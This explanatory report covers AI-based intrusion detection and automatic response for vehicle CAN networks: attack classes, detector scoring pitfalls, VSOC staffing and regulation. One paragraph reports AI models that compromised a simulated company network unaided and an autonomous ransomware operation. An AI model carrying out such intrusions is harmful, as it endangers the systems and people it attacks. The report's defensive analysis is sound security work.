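# AI-based intrusion detection and self-healing for vehicular networks

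## Vehicle networks, the attacks on them, and how detectors are scored

A vehicle's intrusion detection system is software that monitors messages between the vehicle's computers, or between the vehicle and the outside world, and raises an alarm when the traffic looks like an attack. Many recent designs use machine learning. Developers fit a model to recorded normal traffic, and the software flags whatever departs from the model. Some researchers also want the vehicle to act on the alarm, for instance by blocking certain messages, and then restore a safe working state without human direction. They call this last step self-healing. Whether detection, automatic response or self-healing is a good idea depends on how the network works, what an attacker can do to it, and how often the detector is wrong.

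### The network in and around a car

Most functions of a car run on electronic control units (ECUs), small computers that each control one or more functions, such as braking or steering. A conventional car has about 100 of them, according to *Advancing Security in Software-Defined Vehicles* (Sghaier, Hammi and colleagues, 2025). Running a separate wire between every pair would take a lot of copper, so since the early 1990s carmakers have connected ECUs over shared wiring called the Controller Area Network, or CAN bus. A car usually has several of these buses, and a central gateway passes messages between them. The gateway can also serve as a security boundary. For example, it can block messages from the entertainment system to the brakes if its designers wrote a rule for that.

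Newer designs, which the industry calls software-defined vehicles, need fewer ECUs. Each "zonal" ECU handles all the sensors and motors in one part of the car, whatever their function, and a central high-performance computer does the heavy calculation. In Sghaier and colleagues' braking example, the zonal ECU sends readings from nearby sensors to the central computer, which calculates the braking force and sends back a command. The zonal ECU then converts the command into signals for the brakes. These links use Automotive Ethernet, which runs at up to 10 gigabits per second, compared with at most 1 megabit per second for classical CAN. CAN is still the dominant protocol inside vehicles, and researchers have done much of their work on detection there.

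Data enters and leaves the car by several routes. Mechanics plug into a diagnostic port, which US rules have required on all new cars and light trucks since model year 1996. Phones connect by Bluetooth or Wi-Fi. A telematics unit connects the car over the mobile network to the manufacturer's cloud servers, which distribute software updates and collect data about the car. The owner's phone app often works through the same servers. Some vehicles also exchange short radio messages, called V2X messages, with other vehicles, roadside equipment and the like. In most current vehicles, V2X delivers little more than hazard alerts and traffic-light information, though cooperative driving would depend on it heavily. V2X senders can sign their messages with digital credentials, but CAN has no built-in way to do this.

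### What a CAN frame carries, and what it lacks

A message on the CAN bus is called a frame. It starts with a message ID, followed by a code for the length of the data, a payload of up to eight bytes, a checksum and some closing bits. The ID identifies the kind of message, such as "wheel speeds". Every ECU on the bus receives every frame and picks out the IDs it needs. The payload holds one or more signals, which are physical quantities or commands, such as the speed of the front left wheel. Manufacturers usually keep the file that specifies which bits encode which signal confidential, so outside researchers often have to infer what the bytes mean.

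The ID also sets the frame's priority. A 0 on the bus electrically overrides a 1. When two ECUs start sending at the same moment, each sends its ID bit by bit while reading the bus, and an ECU that sends a 1 but reads a 0 stops and tries again later. For example, IDs 15 and 16 are 00000001111 and 00000010000 in eleven bits. The first six bits agree. At the seventh, the sender of 16 sends a 1, reads the other sender's 0, and stops, while frame 15 continues without delay. The frame with the lowest ID always goes first, so engineers give urgent messages low IDs.

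Nothing in the frame proves who sent it. The checksum catches accidental corruption, but any device on the bus can compute a valid one. If a compromised entertainment unit sends a frame with the ID of a brake message, that frame can match a genuine one bit for bit, so the receiving ECU cannot tell them apart. Researchers have proposed adding an authentication code to each message, but the code takes up part of an already tiny payload, and many ECUs are too weak to do cryptography within their real-time deadlines. Detection is attractive largely because a detector only has to listen to the bus, so the ECUs already on it need no changes.

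### Fabrication, suspension and masquerade

*CAN We Trust Your Results?* (Koltai, Ács and Gazdag, 2026) divides attacks on the bus into three classes by what happens to the traffic. In a fabrication attack, the attacker adds false frames while the true sender keeps transmitting. The false frames may have high priority and crowd all others off the bus (denial of service), be random (fuzzing), or target a particular signal. In a suspension attack, the attacker silences an ECU, so other ECUs stop receiving frames they rely on. In a masquerade attack, the attacker silences the true sender and transmits false frames in its place.

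Suppose an ECU sends a certain message every 10 milliseconds, or 100 times a second. The three classes then look like this, with an attacker who fabricates at the same rate as the true sender:

| Traffic | True frames per second | False frames per second | Total a detector counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Fabrication | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Suspension | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Masquerade | 0 | 100 | 100 |

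A program that only counts frames would catch the fabrication and the suspension. It would miss the masquerade, because the false frames keep the original ID and timing, and no true frames remain to conflict with them. Koltai and colleagues call such attacks "timing-opaque". To find one, a detector has to examine the payload, for instance by checking whether the reported speed fits the engine revolutions, or examine physical properties of the transmitted signal.

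Masquerade takes considerable technical skill, but researchers have demonstrated it. Koltai and colleagues cite an earlier review of 42 detectors for in-vehicle networks, in which 86% of the works addressed fabrication and only 7% masquerade. More recent work has moved towards both masquerade and machine learning. A high detection rate means little unless one knows which class of attack the testers used, because fabrication is easier to detect. Fabrication also occurs outside the laboratory. Sghaier and colleagues mention a Toyota RAV4 that thieves stole in 2022 by attacking its CAN bus.

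### From the Jeep Cherokee to apps and cloud services

An attacker has to reach the bus before doing any of this. Academic researchers had shown by 2011 that they could do so over wireless links, but the problem became famous in 2015, when the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek remotely entered a Jeep Cherokee's infotainment system, which runs audio and navigation. From there they reached other systems and interfered with driving functions. *Cloudy View of Auto's Weak Spot* (gHale, 2026) lists steering, brakes and accelerator among them. The infotainment system does not control driving, but the barrier between it and the systems that do was too weak to stop the attack. Fiat Chrysler then recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the United States to install a software fix (Öz, 2026, *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected*).

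The Jeep's flaw was in equipment built into the car, but newly reported flaws are increasingly found elsewhere. Srijita Basu, Miroslaw Staron, Magnus Almgren, Jennifer Horkoff and Christian Berger, of the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology, published a review of 413 reported automotive software vulnerabilities in *Software Quality Journal* on 12 September 2026. The University of Gothenburg's *Your car’s weakest spot may not be in the car* made the review widely known in October. The researchers took records from the US National Vulnerability Database for January 2022 to September 2024, checked them against other sources, and sorted them by affected software, severity and the development stage at which the flaw arose.

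External applications, such as phone apps, websites and cloud services, accounted for the largest share of the flaws at 36.2%, followed by chips and embedded software at 23.5% and telematics at 14.8%. About 45% of the flaws had a high severity rating, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services*. The share in external applications had nearly tripled compared with research covering 2010 to 2019. It still rose when Basu and colleagues applied the earlier study's method to the newer records, so changes in how researchers classify flaws probably don't explain the whole increase. In a separate exercise, they ran five scanning tools over 20 open-source projects used in automotive software or its development and found 827 vulnerable libraries, which are collections of ready-made code that many products may share.

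These numbers count disclosed flaws, not hacked cars, and exploiting a flaw may require access or conditions that attackers rarely have. Öz notes that only 17 automotive-relevant flaws from the study period appeared in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Totals also depend on what researchers include. Basu and Staron (2025), in *Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities*, counted 1,663 flaws for 2018 to September 2024. The 413 records can support claims about where disclosed weaknesses lie, but not about how likely a given driver is to suffer an attack.

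The shift limits what a detector inside the car can achieve. In December 2024 the industry learned that a fault in a cloud service had left data from around 800,000 Volkswagen group electric cars openly accessible on the internet for months, including precise locations and owners' home addresses. According to gHale, ethical hackers found the leak after a whistleblower's tip, and it was closed before criminals used it. A detector on the CAN bus would have had nothing to flag, since every frame on those buses was genuine. To prevent attacks, Basu first advises manufacturers to keep the systems that control the vehicle strictly separate from infotainment and anything else with an outside connection.

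### From traffic to alarm, response and recovery

Network separation can fail, as it did in the Jeep, so the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration recommends layers of protection, including timely detection and response and designs that allow recovery after an incident. In a vehicle, these layers work in sequence.

An attacker might add false wheel-speed frames to the bus. The detector reduces the traffic to a few measurements, such as the gap between successive frames with the same ID or the change in a signal from one frame to the next. From these it computes an anomaly score, which measures how unusual the traffic is, and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a preset threshold. An intrusion response system then picks a countermeasure, which could range from logging the event to having the gateway block the message or switching the affected function to a reduced mode. The car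 may also report to a vehicle security operations centre (VSOC), the team that monitors a manufacturer's fleet. Finally, the car recovers, perhaps by restarting the compromised ECU or reinstalling trusted software, and returns to full function.

A self-healing network recovers from an attack only if detection, response and recovery all succeed. If each succeeded nine times in ten, independently of the others, the network would recover about 73% of the time. A false alarm can trigger the same steps, and an automatic response to it can disable a healthy component in a moving car.

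Detectors reach their verdicts in two main ways. A signature-based detector compares traffic with descriptions of known attacks or with fixed rules, for example that a certain message must never arrive more than 120 times a second. Such rules run fast on weak hardware, and an engineer can read off why an alarm went up. Their weakness is that somebody must have written the right rule beforehand. An anomaly-based detector holds a model of normal traffic instead and flags departures from it. It needs no examples of attacks, so in principle it can catch an unknown attack, one of a type absent from its training data and rules. (Papers often call these "zero-day" attacks.)

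Anomaly-based detectors can raise false alarms because unusual traffic is not always malicious. Recordings of normal driving may not include an emergency stop on ice, a failing sensor or the altered traffic after a software update. Koltai and colleagues point out that a different vehicle, ECU configuration or set of driving conditions can also shift the distribution of messages away from what the detector learned. Anomaly-based detectors also miss attacks that stay within the range of normal traffic. The review of 42 detectors concluded that probably no single method will catch everything, which is an argument for running both kinds of detector side by side.

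### Scoring a detector

Researchers compare detectors by running them on recorded traffic, in which each frame is labeled as attack or normal, and counting four outcomes. Suppose a test contains 100,000 frames, 100 of which belong to an attack, and compares a working detector with a program that never raises an alarm.

| | Attacks flagged (TP) | Attacks missed (FN) | Normal frames flagged (FP) | Normal frames passed (TN) |
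|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working detector | 90 | 10 | 999 | 98,901 |
| Silent program | 0 | 100 | 0 | 99,900 |

The letters stand for true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives. The usual measures all follow from these four counts:

| Measure | Formula | Working detector | Silent program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all frames | 98.99% | 99.90% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 90% | 0% |
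| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 1% | 0% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 8.3% | undefined |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 15.1% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | (recall + 1 − false-positive rate) / 2 | 94.5% | 50% |
| Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) | see below | 0.27 | 0 by convention |

Accuracy is the share of frames that a detector labels correctly. On data with 999 normal frames for every attack frame, the silent program ranks first by this measure. It labels every frame normal, so it is right 99.9% of the time but detects no attacks. An accuracy of 99% on such data is therefore almost no evidence that a detector works.

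Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of normal traffic that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of alarms that are real. The working detector has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, but only 90 of its 1,089 alarms are genuine, so about eleven in twelve are false. On a bus carrying 1,000 frames a second, a 1% false-positive rate means roughly ten false alarms every second. Reducing that to one false alarm per hour of driving would require a rate of about 3 in 10 million. Real detectors can merge neighbouring alarms into one, which helps, but the gap between the two rates is several orders of magnitude.

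The last three measures each try to put the result into one number. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low if either is low. Balanced accuracy averages the detector's success on attacks and its success on normal traffic, so the silent program gets 50%, the same as a coin toss. But it can flatter: the working detector scores 94.5% in spite of its flood of false alarms. The Matthews correlation coefficient uses all four counts:

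MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

It runs from −1 to 1, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The working detector scores 0.27, which is probably the fairest single measure of its performance in the table.

F1 can also mislead, because its formula leaves out true negatives. Koltai and colleagues tested a detector that learns which vehicle states normally occur together. On one public dataset, it reached an F1 of 79.58%, which alone suggests a decent detector, but its balanced accuracy was 50% and its MCC was zero, so it could not separate attacks from normal traffic at all. A program that flagged everything would get the same figures if about two-thirds of the scored items were attacks.

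Sometimes the counts themselves are wrong. While reproducing a widely cited detector, Koltai and colleagues found that the true positives and true negatives appeared to be swapped in its published table, and the original researchers confirmed the inconsistency. The same swap in the invented test above would raise the working detector's F1 from 15.1% to 99.5%.

The choice of threshold can also change a score without any change to the detector. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate. Researchers often plot one against the other for every possible threshold and report the area under the curve, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. This area averages recall over all false-positive rates, including those no driver would tolerate. For their other measures, Koltai and colleagues set each score-based detector's threshold where F1 was highest. This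 treats all detectors alike, but finding that threshold requires labelled attacks, which a manufacturer doesn't have for an unknown attack, so performance on the road is likely to be worse.

The other choice is the unit of scoring. Many detectors classify windows of consecutive frames rather than individual frames, and a common rule labels a window as an attack if it contains at least one malicious frame. If a window contains 50 malicious frames and the detector flags only one, its recall is 2% when scored by frame but 100% when scored by window.

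## The shortage of security staff and the case for automatic response

Detecting an attack does not stop it. In recent years manufacturers have set up vehicle security operations centres (VSOCs), whose analysts decide how to respond to alarms. Researchers who want cars to respond without waiting for these analysts argue that the analysts are too few and too slow. The evidence that they are too slow is much better than the evidence that there are too few.

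### An incident handled by people

In *From ECU to VSOC*, Yekta, Loza and colleagues (2025) describe how a manufacturer could detect unauthorised software installed on an ECU through the diagnostic protocol that workshops use for tests and updates. The car must first log the event, but it lacks the storage, computing power and connection to record and send everything, so engineers decide in advance which events to log. Candidates include invalid requests, such as a diagnostic command received while the car is travelling at high speed; critical operations, such as writing to an ECU's memory; and messages from an unexpected source. For a software installation, Yekta and colleagues also want the log to contain a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the installed data.

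Many cars will not record that fingerprint, so analysts will not be able to examine it. AUTOSAR, a widely used specification for vehicle software, defines security events for only 13 of the protocol's 26 services, and none of those events includes the fingerprint. By Yekta and colleagues' count, the standard events allow full logging of 20 out of 53 known attack techniques and partial logging of another 10.

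The log then has to reach the manufacturer. In *A Multilayered Security Infrastructure for Connected Vehicles*, Häckel, Meyer and colleagues (2023) describe a prototype that they built from a Seat Ateca, connected to a defence centre in the cloud and ran for several months. They wanted to forward all of the car's data for analysis, but the mobile traffic would make a fleet expensive to operate, and a moving car is sometimes out of coverage. Software in the car therefore filters reports and combines those from several detectors before sending anything.

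At the VSOC, automated rules screen the reports first. In the example, they compare the fingerprint with those of the manufacturer's own releases and check whether the car had a service appointment. Routine work at a garage can produce the same log entry as an attack, and the car often lacks the information to distinguish them because the service records and the list of authorised software are on the manufacturer's servers. Yekta and colleagues conclude that most of the attack techniques need this kind of context for reliable detection, but their analysis is theoretical and they leave trials with real vehicles to future work.

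Security teams call this sorting of alerts triage. The remaining alerts go to an analyst, who follows a playbook, a written procedure that includes manual steps. The analyst reads the logs, looks for the root cause and checks whether other cars show the same signs. The manufacturer must then decide whether to let the car drive on with a suspect component or suspend the component until a fix is ready. Hamad, Finkenzeller and colleagues (2024) point out in *REACT* that neither option is attractive, especially if the car depends on the component. The fix is usually a software update, which engineers must write, test and sometimes take through certification.

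Häckel and colleagues give times for responses with and without people:

| Response | Time |
|---|---|
| The car detects the attack and blocks the traffic itself | 0.26 to 0.33 seconds |
| The cloud centre chooses a response automatically and the car applies it | 2.2 to 2.7 seconds |
| Experts inspect the logs before anyone acts | days or weeks |
| The remedy needs a complex software update | up to months |

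They measured the two automatic times on the prototype in five series of tests. The two longer times are general estimates. Hamad and colleagues cite a similar warning from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, that responding to highly critical attacks could take days or even weeks.

People spend much of their effort reading logs and finding causes, but the longest wait can come afterwards, while engineers test and certify the update. Hiring more analysts or using a faster detector would do little to shorten that wait.

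### What the regulations require

Much of this work is a legal duty. In countries that apply the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), a manufacturer needs a certified cyber security management system before an authority will approve a new type of vehicle. The system must include processes to monitor for, detect and respond to attacks. Monitoring must be continual, cover vehicles after their first registration, and include the ability to find attacks in vehicle data and logs. The manufacturer must also respect the privacy of owners and drivers, which limits the data it can upload. The vehicles need measures to detect and prevent attacks and to preserve data for forensic analysis.

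The manufacturer must mitigate threats that need its response "within a reasonable timeframe", but the regulation sets no deadline in hours or days. The approval authority judges the manufacturer's processes. The monitoring rules also do not specify how many analysts are needed or how much of the work software may do. At least once a year, the manufacturer must report what its monitoring found and confirm that its protective measures still work. If the reporting or response is inadequate, the authority can withdraw the certificate, which lasts at most three years.

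The duty to monitor also lasts a long time, because the management system has to cover the "post-production phase", which ends only when no vehicle of the type is still in operation. A manufacturer that launches models faster than old ones disappear from the road therefore has more to monitor every year. UNECE also requires the approval authorities to employ people with cybersecurity skills and knowledge of automotive risk assessment, so regulators and manufacturers need some of the same specialists.

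*Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guidance page from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, says that UN Regulation No. 156 covers software updates and the management systems that manufacturers use to run them. The regulation is relevant because the final repair of an incident is usually an update. ISO/SAE 21434 is the industry's engineering standard for vehicle cybersecurity, and the agency notes that the requirements of Regulation No. 155 map closely onto it. The standard's clause on operations and maintenance includes incident response. According to Hamad and colleagues, incident response aims to provide remedial actions and updates, possibly including changes to a vehicle after its development has finished, and relies on vehicles sharing information about the vulnerability behind the incident.

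### Missing people, missing skills or missing money

ISC2, a nonprofit association that certifies security professionals, runs the best-known survey of the security workforce and for years estimated how many people the field was missing. Security Management's *Mind the Gaps* reports that ISC2 put the gap at 4.8 million in 2024, when the active workforce was 5.5 million. ISC2 calculated the gap by subtracting the number of professionals already at work from the number that respondents said their organisations required. It therefore measures how many more colleagues security staff think they need, which can be far more than employers are trying to hire.

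ISC2 dropped the estimate from *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025) because respondents had come to rank critical skills above more staff. The survey ran online in July and August 2025 and reached 16,029 people responsible for cybersecurity at their workplaces, about a third of them in the United States.

| Share of respondents reporting | 2024 | 2025 |
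|---|---|---|
| The right number of security staff | 30% | 34% |
| Critical or significant skills needs | 44% | 59% |
| Cuts to the security budget | 37% | 36% |
| Layoffs in security | 25% | 24% |

Staffing improved slightly, but the reported lack of skills rose by 15 points in one year. A different mix of respondents may explain part of this large rise. Money is a big part of the problem, as 33% said their organisation lacked the budget for adequate staffing and 29% said it could not afford people with the skills it needed. When ISC2 asked what caused skills shortages, 30% of respondents said they could not find the right people and 29% said they did not have the budget to hire enough of them.

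A smaller survey by SANS, a security training company, and the certification body GIAC also found skills gaps. Their report, *The Evolving Cyber Workforce* (2026), drew on 947 respondents worldwide. According to the summary in GIAC's *Cybersecurity Workforce Study Reports*, 81% of organisations report gaps in the skills they require. ISC2, SANS and GIAC all have a commercial interest in demand for training or certificates, which is a reason to look at evidence from outside these surveys too.

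Job advertisements suggest a less severe shortage. US employers posted 235,786 cybersecurity jobs from January to September 2026, the lowest total for those months in the four years that the staffing firm CyberSN has tracked. Zorz (2026) notes in *The cyber talent shortage?* that this was 26.4% below 2025, an unusually strong year, but only about 4% below 2024. Advertisements don't measure hiring, and a company with a hiring freeze may badly need people it doesn't advertise for. Still, these figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that employers are competing desperately for millions of missing workers.

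The evidence that carmakers cannot find enough analysts comes mostly from other industries. Automotive respondents made up 2% of ISC2's sample, or roughly 320 people, and the published figures don't separate VSOC analysts from those who protect office computers. Of the automotive group, 29% reported security layoffs at their organisation in the past year, compared with 24% of all respondents. Layoffs can leave a VSOC short of staff, but they are the employer's decision and don't show a lack of suitable candidates. The case studies in SANS's report are about Microsoft, the drug and chemicals company Bayer, and Singapore's cybersecurity agency.

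### Testing the argument

Hamad and colleagues argue for response inside the vehicle from the volume of fleet data, the weakness of mobile connections and the delay that people introduce. *Security Challenges in Autonomous Systems Design* (2023) reaches the same conclusion from data volume and slow response. If one adds the staff shortage, the full argument has four premises:

- there are too few analysts;
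- a fleet produces too much data for them;
- cars cannot always reach the VSOC;
- attacks move faster than people.

The surveys suggest that the premise about a shortage of analysts is partly true, but it is more accurate to say that many organisations lack particular skills or the money to pay for them. If money is the constraint, an automated tool helps only if buying and maintaining it costs less than the work it replaces. An organisation that lacks skills also has to consider which skills the tool requires. In ISC2's survey, 41% of respondents said their teams lacked AI skills, more than for any other skill. A manufacturer that buys a machine-learning system to make up for missing staff may therefore still need the AI specialists it couldn't hire.

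Hamad and colleagues write that each connected vehicle can accumulate terabytes of data, and that moving and processing it creates bottlenecks, particularly where hundreds of cars share an area. But cars don't need to send all of it to a VSOC. With good logging and filtering in the car, the analysts' workload depends on the number of alerts, which can still be enormous. If a fleet of a million cars sent one alert per car per month, and an analyst spent ten minutes on each, the manufacturer would need about 1,000 full-time analysts. No carmaker would hire that many, even if there were no labour shortage. Having too few analysts to review every alert is a good reason to automate filtering and triage, but it is no particular reason to let software switch off part of a car.

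The premise about the connection is stronger. A car in a tunnel or an underground car park can get no help from a VSOC, however many people work there, and Hamad and colleagues add that attackers could target the connection itself. The vehicle therefore needs some ability to respond on its own. When there is a connection, however, communicating with the cloud may be only a small part of the response time. In the prototype of Häckel and colleagues, the automatic cloud response took up to 2.7 seconds from the start of the attack, but the exchange with the cloud accounted for at most half a second of that. Moving an application to another computer in the car took up to 1.7 seconds. The in-car response was quicker partly because it used a simpler countermeasure, deleting the malicious data stream from the network switches, so the difference in times does not only reflect where the decision was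 made.

The best-supported premise in the case for automatic response is that people respond too slowly, at least to attacks that interfere with driving. Safety engineers call the time a fault can be present before a hazard occurs the "fault tolerant time interval". It ranges from a few milliseconds to a few seconds, depending on the function. At 130 km/h a car travels about 12 metres in the 0.33 seconds of the slowest in-car response, and about 98 metres in the 2.7 seconds of the slowest cloud response. Even an analyst who responds within five minutes would be too late. Häckel and colleagues consider both of their automatic response times to be in line with the upper limits for common safety goals. Neither would be fast enough for functions with an interval of a few milliseconds, which need protection in place before the attack begins.

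The case for fast automatic containment doesn't depend on a staff shortage, because a VSOC with unlimited analysts would miss the same deadlines. It also covers only part of the problem, since a person may have time to look at slower incidents. The Volkswagen data leak stayed open for months, and an attacker who probes a car's diagnostic functions can leave a trail of failed requests before doing any harm.

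AI may make attacks faster or more numerous. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (SC Media, 2026) reports that the security company Sysdig has documented a fully autonomous ransomware operation outside the laboratory. Both cases make it more plausible that defenders will face attacks that don't have to wait for a human decision. However, the institute's simulated network did not include a CAN bus, brakes or a driver, so its result doesn't measure how quickly AI could attack a vehicle.

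### Sorting alerts and acting on them

A shortage of analysts is most directly a reason to use tools that save analysts' time, and security teams are already adopting them. In ISC2's survey, 28% of respondents had integrated AI security tools into their operations, 19% were testing them and 22% were at an early stage of evaluation. A quarter said their organisation was turning to AI and automation to make up for missing skills. Asked where such tools would improve efficiency fastest, 40% chose network monitoring, which generates many events that someone has to examine.

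Among teams already using AI security tools, 63% reported a significant boost to their productivity, 21% saw no meaningful effect, 12% thought it too early to tell and 3% saw no effect at all. These are opinions about a broad category of tools across all industries, and they don't measure how many real attacks a triage tool wrongly dismissed or how many minutes it saved per alert. A team can feel more productive because it closes alerts faster, even while it misses more attacks. To justify an AI triage tool in a VSOC, a manufacturer would want a trial in which analysts handle comparable alerts with and without it, and someone later checks the alerts it discarded. Häckel and colleagues faced a related problem when they could find no realistic fleet logs in which the true attacks were known, and had to simulate the logs.

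If a triage tool ranks a real attack too low, the alert can stay in the records, and an analyst may still find it when a second car reports the same thing, but if a moving car automatically blocks a genuine message, the effect is immediate. One of the two detectors in Häckel and colleagues' prototype raised seven false alarms during eight hours of normal operation. The false alarms made up 0.02% of the time intervals it assessed for control traffic and about 0.001% of those for video. The team still judged false alarms far too frequent for the detector to trigger countermeasures directly, and thought that customers would not accept even one false warning or disabled function a month.

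How much freedom the response system has also matters. *Security Challenges in Autonomous Systems Design* distinguishes an automated response, which engineers program in advance and which follows every detection of a given attack, from an autonomous response, which the system generates and decides on by itself. Engineers can test a pre-programmed response, such as blocking a camera stream, against a list of driving situations. It is much harder to test every choice an autonomous system might make, and the shortage of staff is not evidence that those choices will be safe. Hamad and colleagues' REACT, which selects among countermeasures inside the vehicle, therefore has to be judged on its own test results.

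Häckel and colleagues recommend that the car first enter a predefined safe mode automatically to contain the attack, that experts then investigate, and that the manufacturer finally supply a software update. This seems the most defensible use of automation on the present evidence, because software acts in the seconds when nobody could help and leaves people the decisions for which there is time. Much work still remains for those people, and the car may spend days or months with reduced functions while the investigation and update proceed as before.

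Automation also needs skilled staff. Yekta and colleagues propose deriving a first set of detection rules from each vehicle model's specification, then adjusting them using false alarms from test vehicles. Staff must repeat this work when a model or its software changes. For the yearly report under Regulation No. 155, a manufacturer that counts an automatic response among its protective measures must also be able to confirm that the response is still effective.

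Hiring patterns fit this picture, although little of the data concerns cars. A report by the AI Workforce Consortium found AI skills in 28.5% of cybersecurity job advertisements in the G7 countries, up from 14.2% a year earlier. Senior roles grew by 65% and junior ones by only 5.9%, according to SC Media. In the United States, advertisements for AI security engineers more than tripled in 2026, but Zorz puts them at only about 2,400, roughly 1% of the total. If automation removes the simple alerts on which junior analysts learn the job, manufacturers may later struggle to find senior analysts who can check the automated systems. In *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI* (Poireault, 2026), ISC2's chief executive, Scott Beale, says that hiring needs where AI and cybersecurity meet remain uncertain, including how AI will change the demand for security professionals.

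## How a detector learns normal traffic inside a vehicle

An automatic response works well only if the alarm that triggers it is accurate. Engineers who train an anomaly-based detector on attack-free recordings must choose the model's inputs, the type of model, and how far traffic may deviate from normal before the detector raises an alarm.

### From a recording to an alarm

*Behavioral Residualization for Unsupervised Intrusion Detection in Automotive CAN Networks* (Hegde, Reddy and Sheelavant, 2026) describes a fairly simple detector that includes every step. For each message ID, the software keeps the latest frames in a window that moves forward one frame at a time. It summarises each window in 14 numbers (features). Five describe the gaps between frames: their mean, standard deviation, median, minimum and maximum. Another five describe the payload, such as the largest change between successive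 frames and the entropy, which measures how unpredictable the bytes are. The other four cover the length of the data, how full the window is, and how long ago the ID last appeared.

The software then compares each feature with its normal values for the same ID:

r = (x − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here x is the feature, μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation in normal traffic, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The result, often called a z-score, is roughly the number of standard deviations between the feature and its normal mean. A gap of 5 milliseconds is ordinary for a message an ECU sends 200 times a second, but very odd for one it sends 100 times a second. A model given only the raw gap can't distinguish the two cases.

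Next, Hegde and colleagues fit a model to the normalised features and use it to give every window an anomaly score. They keep some normal traffic out of the fitting and set the threshold at the score that 1% of its windows exceed. In use, the detector scores new traffic the same way and raises an alarm when a score exceeds the threshold.

The normalisation mattered more than the choice of model. Hegde and colleagues tried six models on a public recording from a Hyundai Sonata. Against false engine-speed messages, five of the six had an F1 of practically zero on the raw features. On the normalised features, all six scored between 0.89 and 0.99. (The sixth, an autoencoder, had already reached 0.97 and fell to 0.90.)

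The most closely studied version, an isolation forest, failed badly against a flood of frames with an ID that the car never normally uses, with an F1 of 0.02. A crude rule that flags unknown IDs, one dominant ID or constant bytes scores above 0.99 on that attack and on the other three in the dataset. This further supports running rules alongside a learned model. It is also a reason to distrust high scores on this dataset, because its attacks are so easy to detect.

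Thresholds set on normal traffic can also produce more false positives than intended. Hegde and colleagues aimed for a false-positive rate of 1%, but the isolation forest flagged 14.7% of the normal windows in the recording with random false frames. A flood of false frames also delays genuine ones, which may explain some of the difference.

A stricter threshold helps only if engineers have enough normal data to set it. The detector in *Deep Defence on Wheels* (Khandelwal and Shreejith, 2026) scores blocks of 100 consecutive message IDs. Its threshold is the lowest that produced no false alarms in a separate set of normal traffic, which contained 150 blocks for the Sonata. If the blocks are independent, zero false alarms in 150 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2% (a standard rule of thumb divides three by the number of trials). A busy bus carries about 2,000 frames, or 20 blocks,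 a second, so a 2% rate would mean a false alarm about every two and a half seconds. The true rate may be far lower, but 150 blocks are too few to establish that, and Khandelwal and Shreejith warn that the zero is not an independent test result.

### What each input can reveal

No model can detect an attack that leaves its inputs unchanged. Researchers have tried five main kinds of input:

| Input | What it can reveal | What it misses or needs |
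|---|---|---|
| Timing of frames | Added or missing frames | Misses false frames with normal timing; needs messages with a regular schedule |
| Order of IDs | Added, missing or misplaced frames | Misses changes confined to the payload |
| Payload bytes | Unusual values or jumps | Has trouble with several signals packed into the same bytes |
| Decoded signals | Values that contradict related signals | Needs the manufacturer's decoding file or a good reconstruction of it |
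| Electrical characteristics | A frame from the wrong ECU | Misses false data from the genuine sender; needs measurements of the wire |

Timing takes the least computation of these, but some messages have no regular gap because ECUs send them only when something happens, such as a door opening. The confidential decoding file specifies which IDs are periodic and which are event-driven, according to *AI-Based Intrusion Detection Systems for In-Vehicle Networks* (Rajapaksha, Kalutarage and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 102 works.

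A detector can learn the order of IDs by storing short sequences, called n-grams, that occur in normal traffic. If the IDs often appear in the order A, B, C but never in the order A, A, B, the detector treats A, A, B as suspicious. Koltai and colleagues included such a detector in their comparison. This method works without interpreting the messages, but it cannot detect a masquerade attack that keeps the usual order.

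Payloads contain sensor readings, categories, constants and counters, and one payload often mixes several of them with unused bits. Shahriar, Xiao and colleagues (2022) argue in *CANShield* that models of the raw bytes therefore tend to raise many false alarms and are hard to interpret. The problem grows with CAN FD, a newer version of the protocol whose payloads can be 64 bytes long. Decoding turns many bits into a few numbers with a physical meaning, such as speed.

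Electrical methods measure small differences in voltage or clock speed between ECUs to check which one sent a frame. They can expose a masquerade attack if the intruder's hardware differs measurably from the true sender's. However, Shahriar and colleagues cite a 2021 demonstration in which attackers altered these characteristics and impersonated another ECU. The check also can't detect that an ECU's own software has been compromised, because its frames still come from the right hardware.

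### A message that arrives every 10 milliseconds

Suppose an ECU sends a message every 10 milliseconds, and the gaps in normal traffic have a standard deviation of 0.5 milliseconds. An attacker begins to add one false frame for every genuine one. Twice as many frames arrive, so the mean gap falls to 5 milliseconds:

z = (5 − 10) / 0.5 = −10

The mean gap is now ten standard deviations below normal. If gaps followed a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), a gap that short would almost never occur by chance, and a threshold of four or five standard deviations would easily catch the attack.

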